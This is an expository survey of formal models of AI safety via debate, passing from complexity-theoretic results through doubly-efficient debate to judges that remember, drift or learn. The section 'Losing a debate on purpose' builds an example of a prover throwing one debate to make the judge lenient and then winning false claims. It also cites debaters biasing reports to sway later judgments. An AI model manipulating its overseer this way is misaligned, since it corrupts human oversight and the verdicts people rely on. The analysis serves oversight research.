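# Formal models of debate with a judge that remembers or learns

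## Debate as a proof system and what it means for the judge to have state

AI safety via debate is a proposed method to supervise and train AI systems on tasks where a person can neither demonstrate good behaviour nor recognise it unaided. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge, who may know far less than either of them, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They modelled it on complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them.

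Two debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then reads everything and names a winner. The game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as an empirical claim. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The considerations for and against each place form a tree, and the judge sees only the one branch that two strong opponents chose to contest.

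Most of the theory covers only yes-or-no claims. A prover argues that the claim is true and a refuter argues that it is false. The judge, known in proof theory as the verifier, reads the transcript (the full sequence of messages) and accepts or rejects the claim.

### Decision problems, guarantees and classes

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about each possible input, such as whether a given number is prime. If the inputs are strings of 0s and 1s, the problem can be represented by the set L of strings for which the answer is yes, which theorists call a language. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines debate in these terms and requires it to be complete and sound. Completeness means that the judge accepts a true claim if the prover argues well, whatever the refuter does. Soundness means that the judge rejects a false claim if the refuter argues well,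 whatever the prover does.

Complexity classes group languages by the resources needed to decide them. "Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n³.

| Class | What deciding a problem in it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular languages | One pass over the input by a machine with a fixed number of internal states | Does the string contain an even number of 1s? |
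| P | Polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
| NP | Polynomial time to check a proof of "yes" that someone else supplies | Can any assignment of values make this logical formula true? |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, with no separate limit on time | Who wins a board game with a polynomial limit on moves? |
| EXPTIME | Time exponential in a polynomial of the input's length | Who wins chess on an n-by-n board, with no such limit? |

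Each class contains the ones above it. P is known to be larger than the regular languages and smaller than EXPTIME. Nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE, though most complexity theorists expect it does.

### Why a fast judge and optimal debaters reach PSPACE

Irving and colleagues study how much debate can add to a weak judge by replacing the human with a polynomial-time algorithm and giving the debaters unlimited computing power. This judge can decide problems in P without help and problems in NP with evidence from a single debater. Each further turn adds one level of the polynomial hierarchy, and if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide any problem in PSPACE.

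A formula with three variables shows the mechanism. Each variable is true (1) or false (0). In the formula, ∃x means "for some value of x", ∀y means "for both values of y", and ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not".

∃x ∀y ∃z : (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (¬y ∨ z)

The prover chooses the ∃ variables and the refuter chooses the ∀ variable, in the order written. The first clause needs x or y to be true, and the other two are both true only when z equals y. So the prover sets x = 1, waits for the refuter's y, and copies it into z. This plan works for either choice of y, and the formula is true exactly when the prover has such a plan.

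If the clauses stay the same but the order changes to ∃z ∀y ∃x, the prover must choose z before learning y. The refuter then gives y the opposite value, and no choice of x satisfies all the clauses. The formula is therefore false, and the refuter has the winning plan.

In both games the judge substitutes three bits into three clauses and checks them. With 300 variables there are 2³⁰⁰ assignments and even more possible plans, but the judge still makes only one substitution. The debaters do the searching, and each has a strong incentive to find the other's weak point.

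A standard polynomial-time translation turns any question in PSPACE into a quantified formula of this kind that is true exactly when the answer is yes. The judge translates the question, lets the debaters fill in the variables, and checks the result. Debate with a polynomial-time judge can therefore decide every question in PSPACE, which is the 2018 theorem. It cannot decide anything beyond PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can go through every possible debate one branch at a time, storing only the current branch and who wins at each open fork. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats the class of questions that such debates can decide as equal to PSPACE.

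The mathematics is much older than its use in AI safety. Li and colleagues trace it to the alternating Turing machines of 1981, and *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* (2012) describes a deterministic verifier who reads an exchange between two opposing provers. Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

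If the prover has no winning plan, then the refuter has one, because denying "some x, for all y, some z" yields "for all x, some y, for all z". Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this holds for any deterministic verifier, and that the verifier's function completely determines which problem the debate decides. A deterministic judge with a fixed rule is therefore complete and sound for some language, though not necessarily the intended one.

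### State within one debate

All of this work, like the rest of debate theory, treats the judge as a fixed function. According to Li and colleagues, every earlier theoretical paper models human judgement as a black-box oracle, which takes a single question and returns an answer. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) state in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that when the oracle's answers are random, the usual model also treats them as independent, even if the same question is asked twice. Iterated amplification, a related proposal in which a person answers hard questions by delegating parts of them to copies of an AI system, also assumes one unchanging expert. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) hope for an agent that approximates a vast team of copies of that expert.

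People remember, tire and learn. A judge with state needs three ingredients:

- a starting state s₀;
- an update rule U, which takes the present state and whatever the judge has just observed and returns the next state;
- an acceptance rule V(s, q, τ), which takes the state s, the question q and the transcript τ and returns a verdict.

The definition is generic. The arguments below are elementary deductions from it and do not rely on published debate theorems, except where a paper is named.

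State that lasts only for a single debate is ordinary. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) defines interactive proofs, which are older than debate and have only one prover, with an explicit initial state for the verifier that holds the input and the verifier's random bits. The judge also keeps state in an example from Irving and colleagues, where Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2ⁿ, far too many for the judge to count. She splits the range in half and says how many primes lie in each part. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two numbers is wrong, and Bob points to it. They halve that range again, and after n rounds a single number is left, which the judge tests for primality. Between rounds, the judge's state consists of the two ends of the current range and Alice's count for it, which the judge updates with simple arithmetic.

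Such memory gives the judge no new power if the updates are fast and the debaters know s₀. Given messages m₁, m₂, …, mₖ, the judge computes s₁ = U(s₀, q, m₁), then s₂ = U(s₁, q, m₂), and so on, and applies V to the last state. Together, these steps compute a single function W(q, τ) of the question and the transcript. If a question of length n allows n² messages and each update takes n³ steps, the updates take n⁵ steps in total, which is still polynomial. W is stateless and gives the same verdict as the judge with memory on every transcript, so the game is unchanged and PSPACE remains the limit.

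That argument relies on two unstated conditions. First, the time limit on each update must depend on the length of the question, not the length of the current state. A rule that writes its state out twice is fast relative to the length of the state, but after 100 messages the state is 2¹⁰⁰ times as long as at the start. Second, the starting state must be common knowledge. If the judge drew s₀ at random and hid it from a debater, a function W would exist for each s₀, but that debater would not know which W it was playing against, and the quantifier argument depends on both sides seeing everything.

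How much of the transcript does the judge have to look at? Very little, as it turns out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if a circuit of m logic gates can compute the judge's verdict, a different debate settles the same question while the judge reads only log₂(m) + 3 bits. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the judge's own calculation. Bob names one gate that he says is wrong, and the judge reads Bob's pointer, the value at that gate and its two inputs. For a verdict that takes about a million gates, this comes to 23 bits. (The judge must still be able to find the right place in the transcript, which a judge restricted to a fixed number of states may be unable to do.)

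### State carried from one debate to the next

The composition argument stops at the end of the debate. A judge who walks into the next one in a state s ≠ s₀ applies a different acceptance rule, V(s, ·, ·), and that rule has its own language:

L_s = { q : ∃m₁ ∀m₂ ∃m₃ … V(s, q, m₁m₂m₃…) = accept }

L_s contains the claims for which the prover has a winning plan against a judge who starts the debate in state s. By the composition argument, V already includes any changes of state during that debate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) has a matching result for its own model, that a valid verifier validates exactly one labelling of the questions, although many verifiers can validate the same labelling. Memory is therefore harmless as long as it changes the judge's habits without changing the language. For example, a judge who learns to check the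 most likely error first will finish sooner and accept the same claims.

Optimal play guarantees correct verdicts on every question in every debate only if L_s equals the intended language L for every reachable state s. The reachable states must include any state that some sequence of questions and transcripts could produce, including transcripts in which a debater played badly. The guarantee can therefore fail in a later debate even if L_s equals L in the starting state.

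The earlier formula shows how this can happen with a two-state judge. In the strict state, the judge checks all three clauses; in the lenient state, the judge skips the middle one, y ∨ ¬z. With the quantifier order ∃x ∀y ∃z, the formula is true and the prover wins in either state. With the order ∃z ∀y ∃x, the formula is false, but the lenient judge checks only (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬y ∨ z), so the prover can win by setting z = 1 and later x = 1. Skipping a check can only enlarge L_s, so it threatens soundness but not completeness. A judge who became suspicious and added an extra requirement would instead threaten completeness.

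Even a short time in a wrong state can cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who do not know the judge's rule and must learn the right answers from verdicts alone. For every constant d > 1, they construct a case in which the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes when all verdicts follow the true rule, but k corrupted verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true labels except for k corrupted ones, good algorithms make only a lower-order number of mistakes beyond k. The theorem covers arbitrary corruptions, which need not come from a drifting judge, but a judge who is in a bad state for k debates could produce them.

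### Losing a debate on purpose

Whether the judge ever ends up in a bad state depends partly on the debaters. Irving and colleagues consider memory across debates, but only for the debaters. They argue that a debater gains nothing from remembering earlier games at optimal play, because in a repeated zero-sum game a strategy that treats each game as separate does at least as well. This argument holds only if every game has the same rules. If the judge changes from one debate to the next, the transcript of each debate helps determine the rules of later ones.

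We can add an update rule to the two-state judge. The judge starts strict and becomes permanently lenient if it sees the prover's last move make a formula false when the other value would have satisfied it. The judge takes such a move for clumsiness and concludes that the prover is harmless. The first debate is about the true formula, and the next ten are about formulas built like the false one.

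A prover who treats each debate separately wins the first and loses the other ten, and all eleven verdicts are correct. In those ten, the refuter's replies leave the prover no winning last move, so the judge sees no mistake and stays strict.

A prover that maximizes wins over the whole series instead loses the first debate on purpose. It sets x = 1, waits for y, and then sets z to the wrong value. The refuter cannot prevent this, because the prover moves last and can choose a wrong z after either choice of y. The judge rejects a true claim and becomes lenient, and the prover then wins ten debates on false claims. It has ten wins instead of one, and all eleven verdicts are wrong. Losing the first debate increases the prover's total wins whenever at least two false claims follow; with only one, the total is the same.

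The example is contrived, and a judge with a better update rule would resist it. But the single-debate theorem does not rule it out, because each later verdict is the correct outcome of optimal play given the judge's state at the time.

A debater may be able to influence a judge's later decisions without losing the current debate. Holland and colleagues note that a true claim usually has many winning arguments, so a debater can choose among them for other purposes, which might include "influencing subsequent judgments". In their example, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe using evidence chosen to hint at neglected maintenance, which the judge was never asked about. They also prove a quantitative version for a protocol in which the prover reports a probability in each of T rounds. The prover shifts every report by a small amount Δ, up or down depending on a hidden fact. Below a certain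 size, the shift barely affects who wins, but the information the judge receives about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until the judge has nearly all of it. Their model doesn't cover what the judge does with that information in the next debate, but the theorem shows that requiring correct verdicts does not tightly limit what a transcript can put into a judge's memory.

### State changed by learning

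So far the judge has updated only on questions and transcripts. Learning begins when U also takes in feedback on whether the verdict was right. Requiring L_s to equal L from the start then makes little sense, since a judge that met this requirement would have nothing to learn. The natural standard is a limit on how many wrong verdicts the judge gives while learning, and different learning rules achieve different limits.

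A judge that learns needs feedback, which is hard to obtain because debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check independently. If the correct answer arrived after every debate, the debate might be unnecessary. Irving and colleagues faced this problem in their own experiment and chose not to train the judge together with the debaters, because doing so would presuppose knowing the truth at the time of the game. Feedback on only a sample of questions, or feedback that comes much later, partly avoids this objection. Irving and colleagues also suggest that human judges may improve with practice or teaching, but their theorem does not model a judge who improves.

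### The designed judge and the given judge

The 2018 theorem is that, for any problem in PSPACE, "we can choose a polynomial time judge" so that optimal play solves it. The judge is chosen to fit the problem, and Irving has elsewhere described the human in this analogy as a "choosable" algorithm. A result of the form "judges of this kind decide this class" therefore means that for each language in the class a suitable judge of that kind exists, and that no judge of that kind decides a language outside the class.

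With a human judge the order is reversed, because the acceptance rule already exists and one has to find out which language it determines. A judge who always sides with the prover also runs in polynomial time, but the corresponding language contains every claim, true or false.

Irving and colleagues tested debate with a fixed, imperfect judge. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, then froze it and used it as the judge. Two debaters, played by a search algorithm, each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels, six in total. One debater was always honest and the other always lied. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time from random pixels, while the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of debates. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. Debate helped a great deal, but near-optimal play against the six-pixel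 judge still produced the wrong answer on about one image in nine, with the successful lies concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. More search by the honest debater might not remove these errors, because the judge's rule may favour the liar on some images.

Irving and colleagues worry most that human judges will show belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion already seemed true. They infer from the PSPACE result that, above some threshold of judging ability, debate is limited mainly by the strength of the debaters, and they leave open whether people are above that threshold.

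State widens the gap between a designed judge and a human one. A designer who has found a good acceptance rule can satisfy the condition on reachable states simply by resetting the judge to s₀ after every debate. A person cannot be reset, so the nearest substitute is to bring in a fresh judge each time, which works only to the extent that fresh judges arrive in states whose language is the intended one.

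## Doubly-efficient debate, which assumes a judge without memory

The PSPACE theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power and replaces the human judge with an algorithm. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023; presented at ICML 2024) changes both assumptions. In its model, an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with no time limit, and the judge can ask a person questions. The judge must also work much faster than the debaters, so the model is efficient on both sides.

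Doubly-efficient debate models the person as a black-box "human oracle" that answers yes or no. Because people disagree and waver, the main theorem uses a stochastic oracle. Each question has a fixed probability of being answered "yes", and each reply is drawn independently with that probability. The oracle has no state, so its earlier answers don't affect later ones.

The debaters argue about the output of a computation M that consults this oracle. In practice M is a set of plain-language instructions. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and the instructions are to find the relevant studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws, and combine the rest statistically. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement, so that step is a question to the oracle. Because the oracle's replies are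 random, M's output is random too. The claim counts as true if M outputs "yes" with probability above 2/3, and as false if that probability is below 1/3. A person could settle the claim by carrying out M in full, but M might contain many thousands of such questions, and debate is meant to reduce the judge's work to checking one of them.

### One debate, step by step

The prover claims that M outputs "yes" with probability at least 2/3. The debate then follows M's run one bit at a time, for T rounds. In round t:

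1. The prover reports a number p̂ₜ, the probability that the next bit is 1 given the earlier bits that this step reads. If the step asks a person something, p̂ₜ is the chance that the person says yes.
2. The debaters toss a joint coin. Each side supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two and drops the whole part, so that 0.62 and 0.81 give 0.43. Separate copies of the debaters supply the numbers, which stops either side from fitting its number to the other's.
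3. The next bit is 1 if the result is at most p̂ₜ, and 0 otherwise.
4. The refuter may abort the debate, which amounts to saying that p̂ₜ is wrong.

If one of the two numbers is uniformly random, the result is too, whatever the other number is, so one honest debater is enough to make the coin fair. Without the coin, a prover could accurately report a probability of 3/4 and then write down "yes" every time.

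If the refuter never aborts, the judge goes by the last bit and asks nobody anything. If the refuter aborts in round t, the judge checks only that report. The judge puts the disputed question to the oracle r times, works out the fraction of "yes" replies, and rules against the prover if the fraction differs from p̂ₜ by 1/(4d) or more. Otherwise the prover wins the whole debate. The constants are

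d = ⌈150K⌉ and r = 192 · d² · log 100,

where K measures how sensitive M is to changes in the oracle, and the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose the prover leaves out one of the caffeine studies and reports that a person would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If the refuter aborts, human raters look at that study, and the prover wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

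Honest debaters also need these probabilities, which they estimate by using what they learned in training to predict what people would say. Each debater simulates the answer R = 192 · d² · log(100T) times and takes the average. An honest refuter aborts when its average differs from the prover's report by at least 1/(2d).

### The theorem and its condition on M

M is K-Lipschitz at the oracle O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input,

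|P[M outputs 1 with O] − P[M outputs 1 with O′]| < K · max over z of |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

So if no question's probability moves by more than one percentage point, the output's probability moves by less than K points.

K is very large for a computation that makes queries about a thousand studies and outputs yes only if every reply is yes. If each reply is yes with probability 0.9999, the output is yes about 90 per cent of the time. Lowering each probability by a tenth of a percentage point reduces that to 33 per cent, so K is at least 570. A majority vote over a thousand replies, each yes with probability 0.6, has a K of about 8, because overturning the majority takes a shift of roughly ten percentage points in each probability. If K were below 1/3, human judgement would never decide the claim, because even changing every reply could not move the probability of a yes output from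 above 2/3 to below 1/3.

By Theorem 6.2, debate can decide any problem that a K-Lipschitz computation decides in T steps with oracle questions of length l. A true claim wins with probability at least 3/5 if the prover is honest, and a false claim wins with probability at most 2/5 if the refuter is honest. The honest debaters' time grows as K²T log T, the judge's time as K² + l log T, and the number of questions to the human oracle as K². Because the number of questions does not depend directly on T, debate saves questions for large T if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. The saving is greatest when K stays constant.

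The choice of d comes from the proof. If every report is within 1/d of the truth, the coin tosses are equivalent to running M with a slightly different oracle. The Lipschitz condition then keeps the output's probability within K/d ≤ 1/150 of the right value. Unlucky samples lower the guarantee for true claims to about 0.63, which is still above 3/5.

### Twenty million answers to one question

For K = 1, d is 150 and r, the number of answers, is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million. The logarithm must be natural for 2e^(−R/192d²) to equal 1/(50T), as the proof requires. At a minute per answer, one disputed question would take about 330,000 hours, or 166 working years. For K = 8, the number of answers rises to about 1.3 billion.

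Those constants are conservative. With wider tolerances, the same argument needs fewer than a thousand answers for K = 1, but the margin between true and false claims is smaller. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Lean version uses an outside source of randomness instead of a joint toss, and its constants differ from the paper's. They advise anyone who is unsure to trust the Lean constants, so the figure of 20 million applies to the protocol as printed in the paper.

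The Lean code also shows the missing memory. In the excerpt from Irving (2023), *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, a query consists of the oracle's name and the bits of the question, with no place for earlier questions or replies.

The theorem relies on this assumption in two places. First, the judge's sampling check treats r replies to one question as r independent draws. Second, the guarantee of 3/5 against 2/5 is weak, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest running the whole debate several times and taking the majority verdict. The debaters flip new coins in each run, but the human's answers are independent across runs only if the human forgets the earlier runs.

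### A judge who repeats the first answer

The calculations in this part and the next are not published results. They apply standard probability to the constants above, with K = 1, which gives these margins:

| Quantity | In general | For K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at which the judge rules against the prover | 1/(4d) | 1/600 |
| Honest prover's own error, barring bad luck | below 1/(8d) | below 1/1200 |
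| Judge's sampling error, barring bad luck | below 1/(8d) | below 1/1200 |
| Gap at which an honest refuter aborts | 1/(2d) | 1/300 |
| Error in the reports that the proof can absorb | below 1/d | below 1/150 |

Suppose an oracle answers yes to the disputed question with probability 3/4 the first time and then repeats that answer, as a consistent person might. Each reply on its own is still yes with probability 3/4, but the sample mean is now either 0 or 1. An honest prover who reports 3/4 is therefore off by 3/4 or 1/4, and always loses because the tolerance is 1/600. A dishonest refuter can win by waiting for such a question and aborting, so the guarantee of 3/5 for true claims drops to zero wherever M is sure to ask one.

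A prover does better by lying and reporting 1 instead of the true value of 3/4, because it then wins the check whenever the first reply is yes, which happens with probability 3/4. An honest refuter who correctly objects to that report usually loses. Soundness fails along with completeness, since a false claim can win with probability 3/4 after an abort.

Even much weaker memory limits the accuracy of the judge's average. If every pair of replies has a small correlation ρ, the variance of the average never falls below ρ · p(1 − p), however many replies the judge collects. For p = 3/4, a ρ of about 4 in a million keeps the standard deviation at or above 1/1200, which is the whole allowance for the judge's sampling error.

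### A judge who drifts a little

The theorem doesn't need full independence, though. Suppose the oracle remembers all earlier questions and answers but, whatever they were, its probability of answering yes next stays within 1/1200 of a reference value p. This value could be the fraction of people who answer yes when they have seen no other question.

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality covers this case. It bounds sums of random terms that may depend on the past, provided that each term is zero on average given that past and stays within a fixed range. Let Xᵢ be the i-th reply, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let qᵢ be its probability of being 1 given everything before it. The difference Xᵢ − qᵢ averages zero after any history and lies in a range of width 1, so

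P(|average of Xᵢ − average of qᵢ| ≥ s) ≤ 2e^(−2rs²).

With r = 19.9 million and s = 1/1200, the exponent is −27.6 and the bound is about 2 in 10¹². By assumption, the average of the qᵢ is within 1/1200 of p, so the sample mean is less than 1/600 from p and a prover who reported p passes the check.

That leaves no room for the prover's own estimation error, which may be as large as 1/1200. Halving the permitted drift to 1/2400 makes room for it. The judge's sampling error must then also stay below 1/2400. The chance that it doesn't is at most 2 in 1,000, which is still below the 1 in 50 that the published proof allows.

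Drift also weakens soundness, because it may favour the liar. With a memoryless oracle, an abort reliably succeeds against any report that is off by 3/1200 or more. If the judge's oracle can lean towards the false report by 1/1200, that threshold rises to 4/1200. An honest refuter should therefore wait for a measured gap of 5/1200 instead of 4/1200. The lies it lets through are then smaller than 6/1200, and the proof tolerates any below 8/1200. A false claim therefore still wins at most 2/5 of the time, though the proof has less margin.

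In a retuned protocol, the judge must widen the tolerance to protect an honest prover from drift, and a liar can then exploit both the wider tolerance and the drift itself. Undetected lies can thus reach about twice the drift, and the Lipschitz condition multiplies them by K. A false claim starts below 1/3 and has to stay below 1/2, so the limit by this route is a drift of about 1/(12K), or eight percentage points for K = 1. Past that limit, more sampling does not help, because the extra replies have drifted too.

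A defence against biased debaters makes the judge's drift more dangerous. The hidden shifts that Holland and colleagues study go unpunished up to 1/(16d) per report. Their remedy lets the refuter challenge the average bias over the last N rounds, with a threshold of 1/(4d√N), so a longer window can catch a smaller bias. But the judge measures that bias against the oracle, so it can't tell an oracle that is biased in the same direction every round from a biased prover. A constant oracle bias of 1/1200 reaches the threshold at N = 4, and an honest prover would be blamed for it.

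### The right answer when order matters

Both cases assumed a reference probability for each question. If the oracle's replies depend on earlier questions, someone has to specify which probability is correct.

A person who carries out the caffeine instructions from beginning to end will have judged 499 studies before reaching the five-hundredth, and may have grown stricter along the way. In the debate, the judge shows that same study to raters who have seen none of the others. The two procedures can give different probabilities, so a prover who reports the single person's probability will lose to an abort that measures the raters' probability.

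Either reading makes the claim well defined. If M means "ask a fresh person at every step", the theorem applies as it stands. If M means "ask one person, in this order, from this starting state", the judge must take every rater through all the earlier questions before reaching the disputed one, which eliminates the reduction in work that debate was supposed to bring.

The theory gives no reason to call one reading more accurate. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. On that view, an order effect is an ambiguity in the instructions that whoever writes M has to resolve. The first reading seems the better choice, mainly because a judge can feasibly check it.

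Fresh raters restore independence if the judge draws them at random from a large, stable pool, asks each one once, and keeps them from conferring. Their replies then behave like independent draws at the pool's average rate. A rater's personal memory is harmless here, since nobody answers twice. The whole pool's answers can still shift, for instance after a change in the written guidelines or a well-publicised earlier verdict. The raters must also see only the disputed step, because a persuasive passage elsewhere in the debate may push all of them the same way.

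### Measured history effects in language-model judges

When the judge is a language model, starting a new conversation for each question provides a fresh rater at little cost. Running many questions through one conversation costs even less, and Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, measured how this affects the verdicts.

Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a piece of code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy, with 21 test items in each area. A model saw an item either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier exchanges, in which 90 per cent of the answers had been "yes", 90 per cent had been "no", or the two were balanced. Temkit ran each condition ten times, for a total of 84,088 calls. On average, the history moved the probability of "no" by about five percentage points. Five earlier exchanges had as much effect as fifty,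 and the standardised effect was about twice as large on items where the model's answers had varied without any history.

The result comes from a single-author preprint, and about 7 per cent of the responses could not be parsed as yes or no. On the least favourable assumption about those responses, the standardised effect shrinks from 0.17 to 0.025. The direction of the effect is even less clear than its size. Temkit describes the shift as conformity with the earlier answers, but the reported average is negative, which by the paper's definition means a move away from them.

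According to the survey of earlier studies in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), language models give a document a lower relevance score after judging highly relevant ones, but a previous score for the same item pulls the new score towards it. The second effect is the closest to the situation of a judge who hears the same question repeatedly. It can arise unintentionally, because an old score can stay in the context as a tag on a revised text or as the result of an earlier round of self-evaluation (*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, 2026).

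A shift of five points is thirty times the published tolerance of 1/600. A retuned protocol could tolerate it only for K below about 1.7, and the larger shift on uncertain items might be too much even for K = 1. Temkit recommends a fresh context for each item, which removes the problem. All of Temkit's judges were language models, so the size of the effect in human raters is a separate question.

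### Oracles that are wrong about some questions

A judge without memory can still make systematic errors. Independent sampling removes noise, but if most people misread a certain kind of statistical table, the majority answer from 20 million people will still be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can verify a computation if the oracle errs on an arbitrary set of questions of limited size, and whether it can do so if the errors are arbitrary but fall on a random set of questions.

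A later approach places a requirement on the computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) calls a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Errors and history effects therefore don't affect the output if together they change no more than that fraction of answers. For such computations, a single prover can convince the judge without a refuter. If the questions do not depend on earlier answers, the number of oracle queries the judge makes grows roughly as 1/ε.

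They suggest making computations robust through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or by taking the majority answer of several people. This works when people's errors are independent. If five such raters are each wrong one time in ten, the majority is wrong less than one time in a hundred. But if their errors always coincide, because the same feature of a question misleads them all, the majority is still wrong one time in ten.

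Li and colleagues add a similar requirement to debate by letting the refuter win if the prover's argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts. Their oracle is still a fixed function, as it is in the recursive protocol of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025).

A post from the UK AI Security Institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes letting the refuter choose the human's errors. Before the debate, the refuter picks a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of some agreed distribution, and it can then change the oracle's answers to those questions however it likes. With unlimited debaters, the prover can win exactly when it has an argument that holds up despite errors on any such set. The choice of distribution is a problem because trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that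 are rare in ordinary life, and most of the judge's questions could then fall in the small fraction that people get wrong. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asks how anyone could check a value of ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answer.

Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption that the human defines the truth and treat each statement as simply true or false. One language model defends the statement, and a human checker runs checks on it and may make mistakes. The checker accepts after enough passed checks and rejects at the first failure. For each round, an application must supply a limit on how often a check passes a false claim and another on how often the checker carries out the check wrongly. These limits must hold after every possible history, much like the drift condition above, so the guarantee does not require independence between rounds.

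In their example, an organiser checks a conference schedule against one randomly chosen requirement at a time. Suppose there are 20 requirements, the schedule breaks one, and the organiser gets one check in a thousand wrong. The schedule then passes sixty checks in a row with a probability of about 5 per cent. A schedule without conflicts passes all sixty with a probability of at least 94 per cent, and every further check lowers both figures. Fatigue worsens this trade-off, because a tired organiser makes more mistakes and the limit on errors has to hold for the last check as well as the first.

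## A finite-state judge reading a debate both sides can see

A judge with polynomial time can write down an entire debate and go back over any part of it. *The Complexity of Debate Checking* (Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, 2014) studies judges with much less memory. The weakest has a fixed number of internal states, however long the question and the debate are, so it cannot even count the messages it reads. The questions that debate can settle with such a judge depend mainly on whether the judge can toss coins in secret.

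### A judge that reads in order and never speaks

The question is on one tape and the debate is on another. The judge can move its reading head over the question in both directions, one cell at a time. The prover and the refuter take turns writing single symbols on the debate tape. The judge reads these symbols in order and cannot return to one it has passed. Some judges also have a work tape for notes, and the memory limit restricts the length of that tape. A judge with constant memory has to keep everything it remembers in its internal state.

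In a complete-information debate, each debater sees everything both have written so far. Neither sees the judge's coin flips, and the judge sends no messages that could reveal the flips. The debate may go on forever, because a debater who is about to lose may prefer to keep the judge reading.

The judge's silence limits what a debate can establish. Demirci and colleagues cite a result by Feige and Shamir about finite-state judges who talk privately with each debater. With such a judge, the debaters can establish any "yes" answer that some computer program would eventually confirm. That includes "yes" answers to questions no program can decide in general, such as whether a given program will ever stop.

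### Memory without coins

If the judge tosses no coins, both debaters can always work out its exact configuration (its internal state, its notes and the positions of its heads). They are in effect playing a board game in which the configurations are the positions. Two debates that bring the judge to the same configuration have the same possible continuations, so one can work backwards from the verdicts and label each configuration with its winner, ignoring how the debate got there.

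With s cells of memory, where s is at least log n, the judge has 2^O(s) configurations, where O(s) means at most a fixed multiple of s. A deterministic computer can label them all in 2^O(s) steps. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved that if the judge has no time limit, debate can decide every problem that such a computer can solve in 2^O(s) steps. Debate therefore decides exactly this class of problems, which is called DTIME(2^O(s)).

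Logarithmic memory therefore gives P, and polynomial memory gives EXPTIME. Unless PSPACE and EXPTIME are equal, polynomial memory goes beyond the limit in the 2018 theorem, because the debate no longer has to be short. For example, the debaters can call out moves in a chess game on an n-by-n board while the judge keeps track of the position in polynomial memory. The game may last for exponentially many moves, but a judge allowed to run that long can follow it to the end. The judge can also count the moves and stop any game that has more moves than there are possible positions. The earlier argument that memory adds nothing within a single debate fails here, because the equivalent judge without memory would have to read an exponentially long transcript.

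At the other extreme, a judge with constant memory and no coins decides only the regular languages, which a finite-state machine can decide without debaters. For example, it cannot decide whether a string is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same in both directions. To compare the second symbol with the second-last, the judge has to move from one to the other, and a fixed number of states cannot record an arbitrary distance. The debaters could direct it, but it could not detect a false direction.

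Coins change these results, as Demirci and colleagues show:

| Judge's memory | Time | Private coins | What debate decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | No limit | None | Regular languages |
| Constant | No limit | A constant number | P |
| Logarithmic | No limit | None | P |
| Logarithmic | Polynomial | A constant number | P |
| Logarithmic | Polynomial | Logarithmic or more | PSPACE |
| Polynomial | No limit | None | EXPTIME |
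| No separate limit | Polynomial | Any number, including none | PSPACE |

Debate with a finite-state judge thus decides P instead of only the regular languages when the judge can toss a constant number of coins. Giving that judge logarithmic memory as well adds nothing more, because a judge who tosses r coins amounts to 2^r deterministic judges reading the same debate, one for each outcome. If r is constant, a single machine with logarithmic memory can follow all of them at once, and debate with such a machine decides only P. If r grows like log n, there are polynomially many judges, and following them all would take polynomial memory, so the argument no longer applies.

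### Tracking one head in secret

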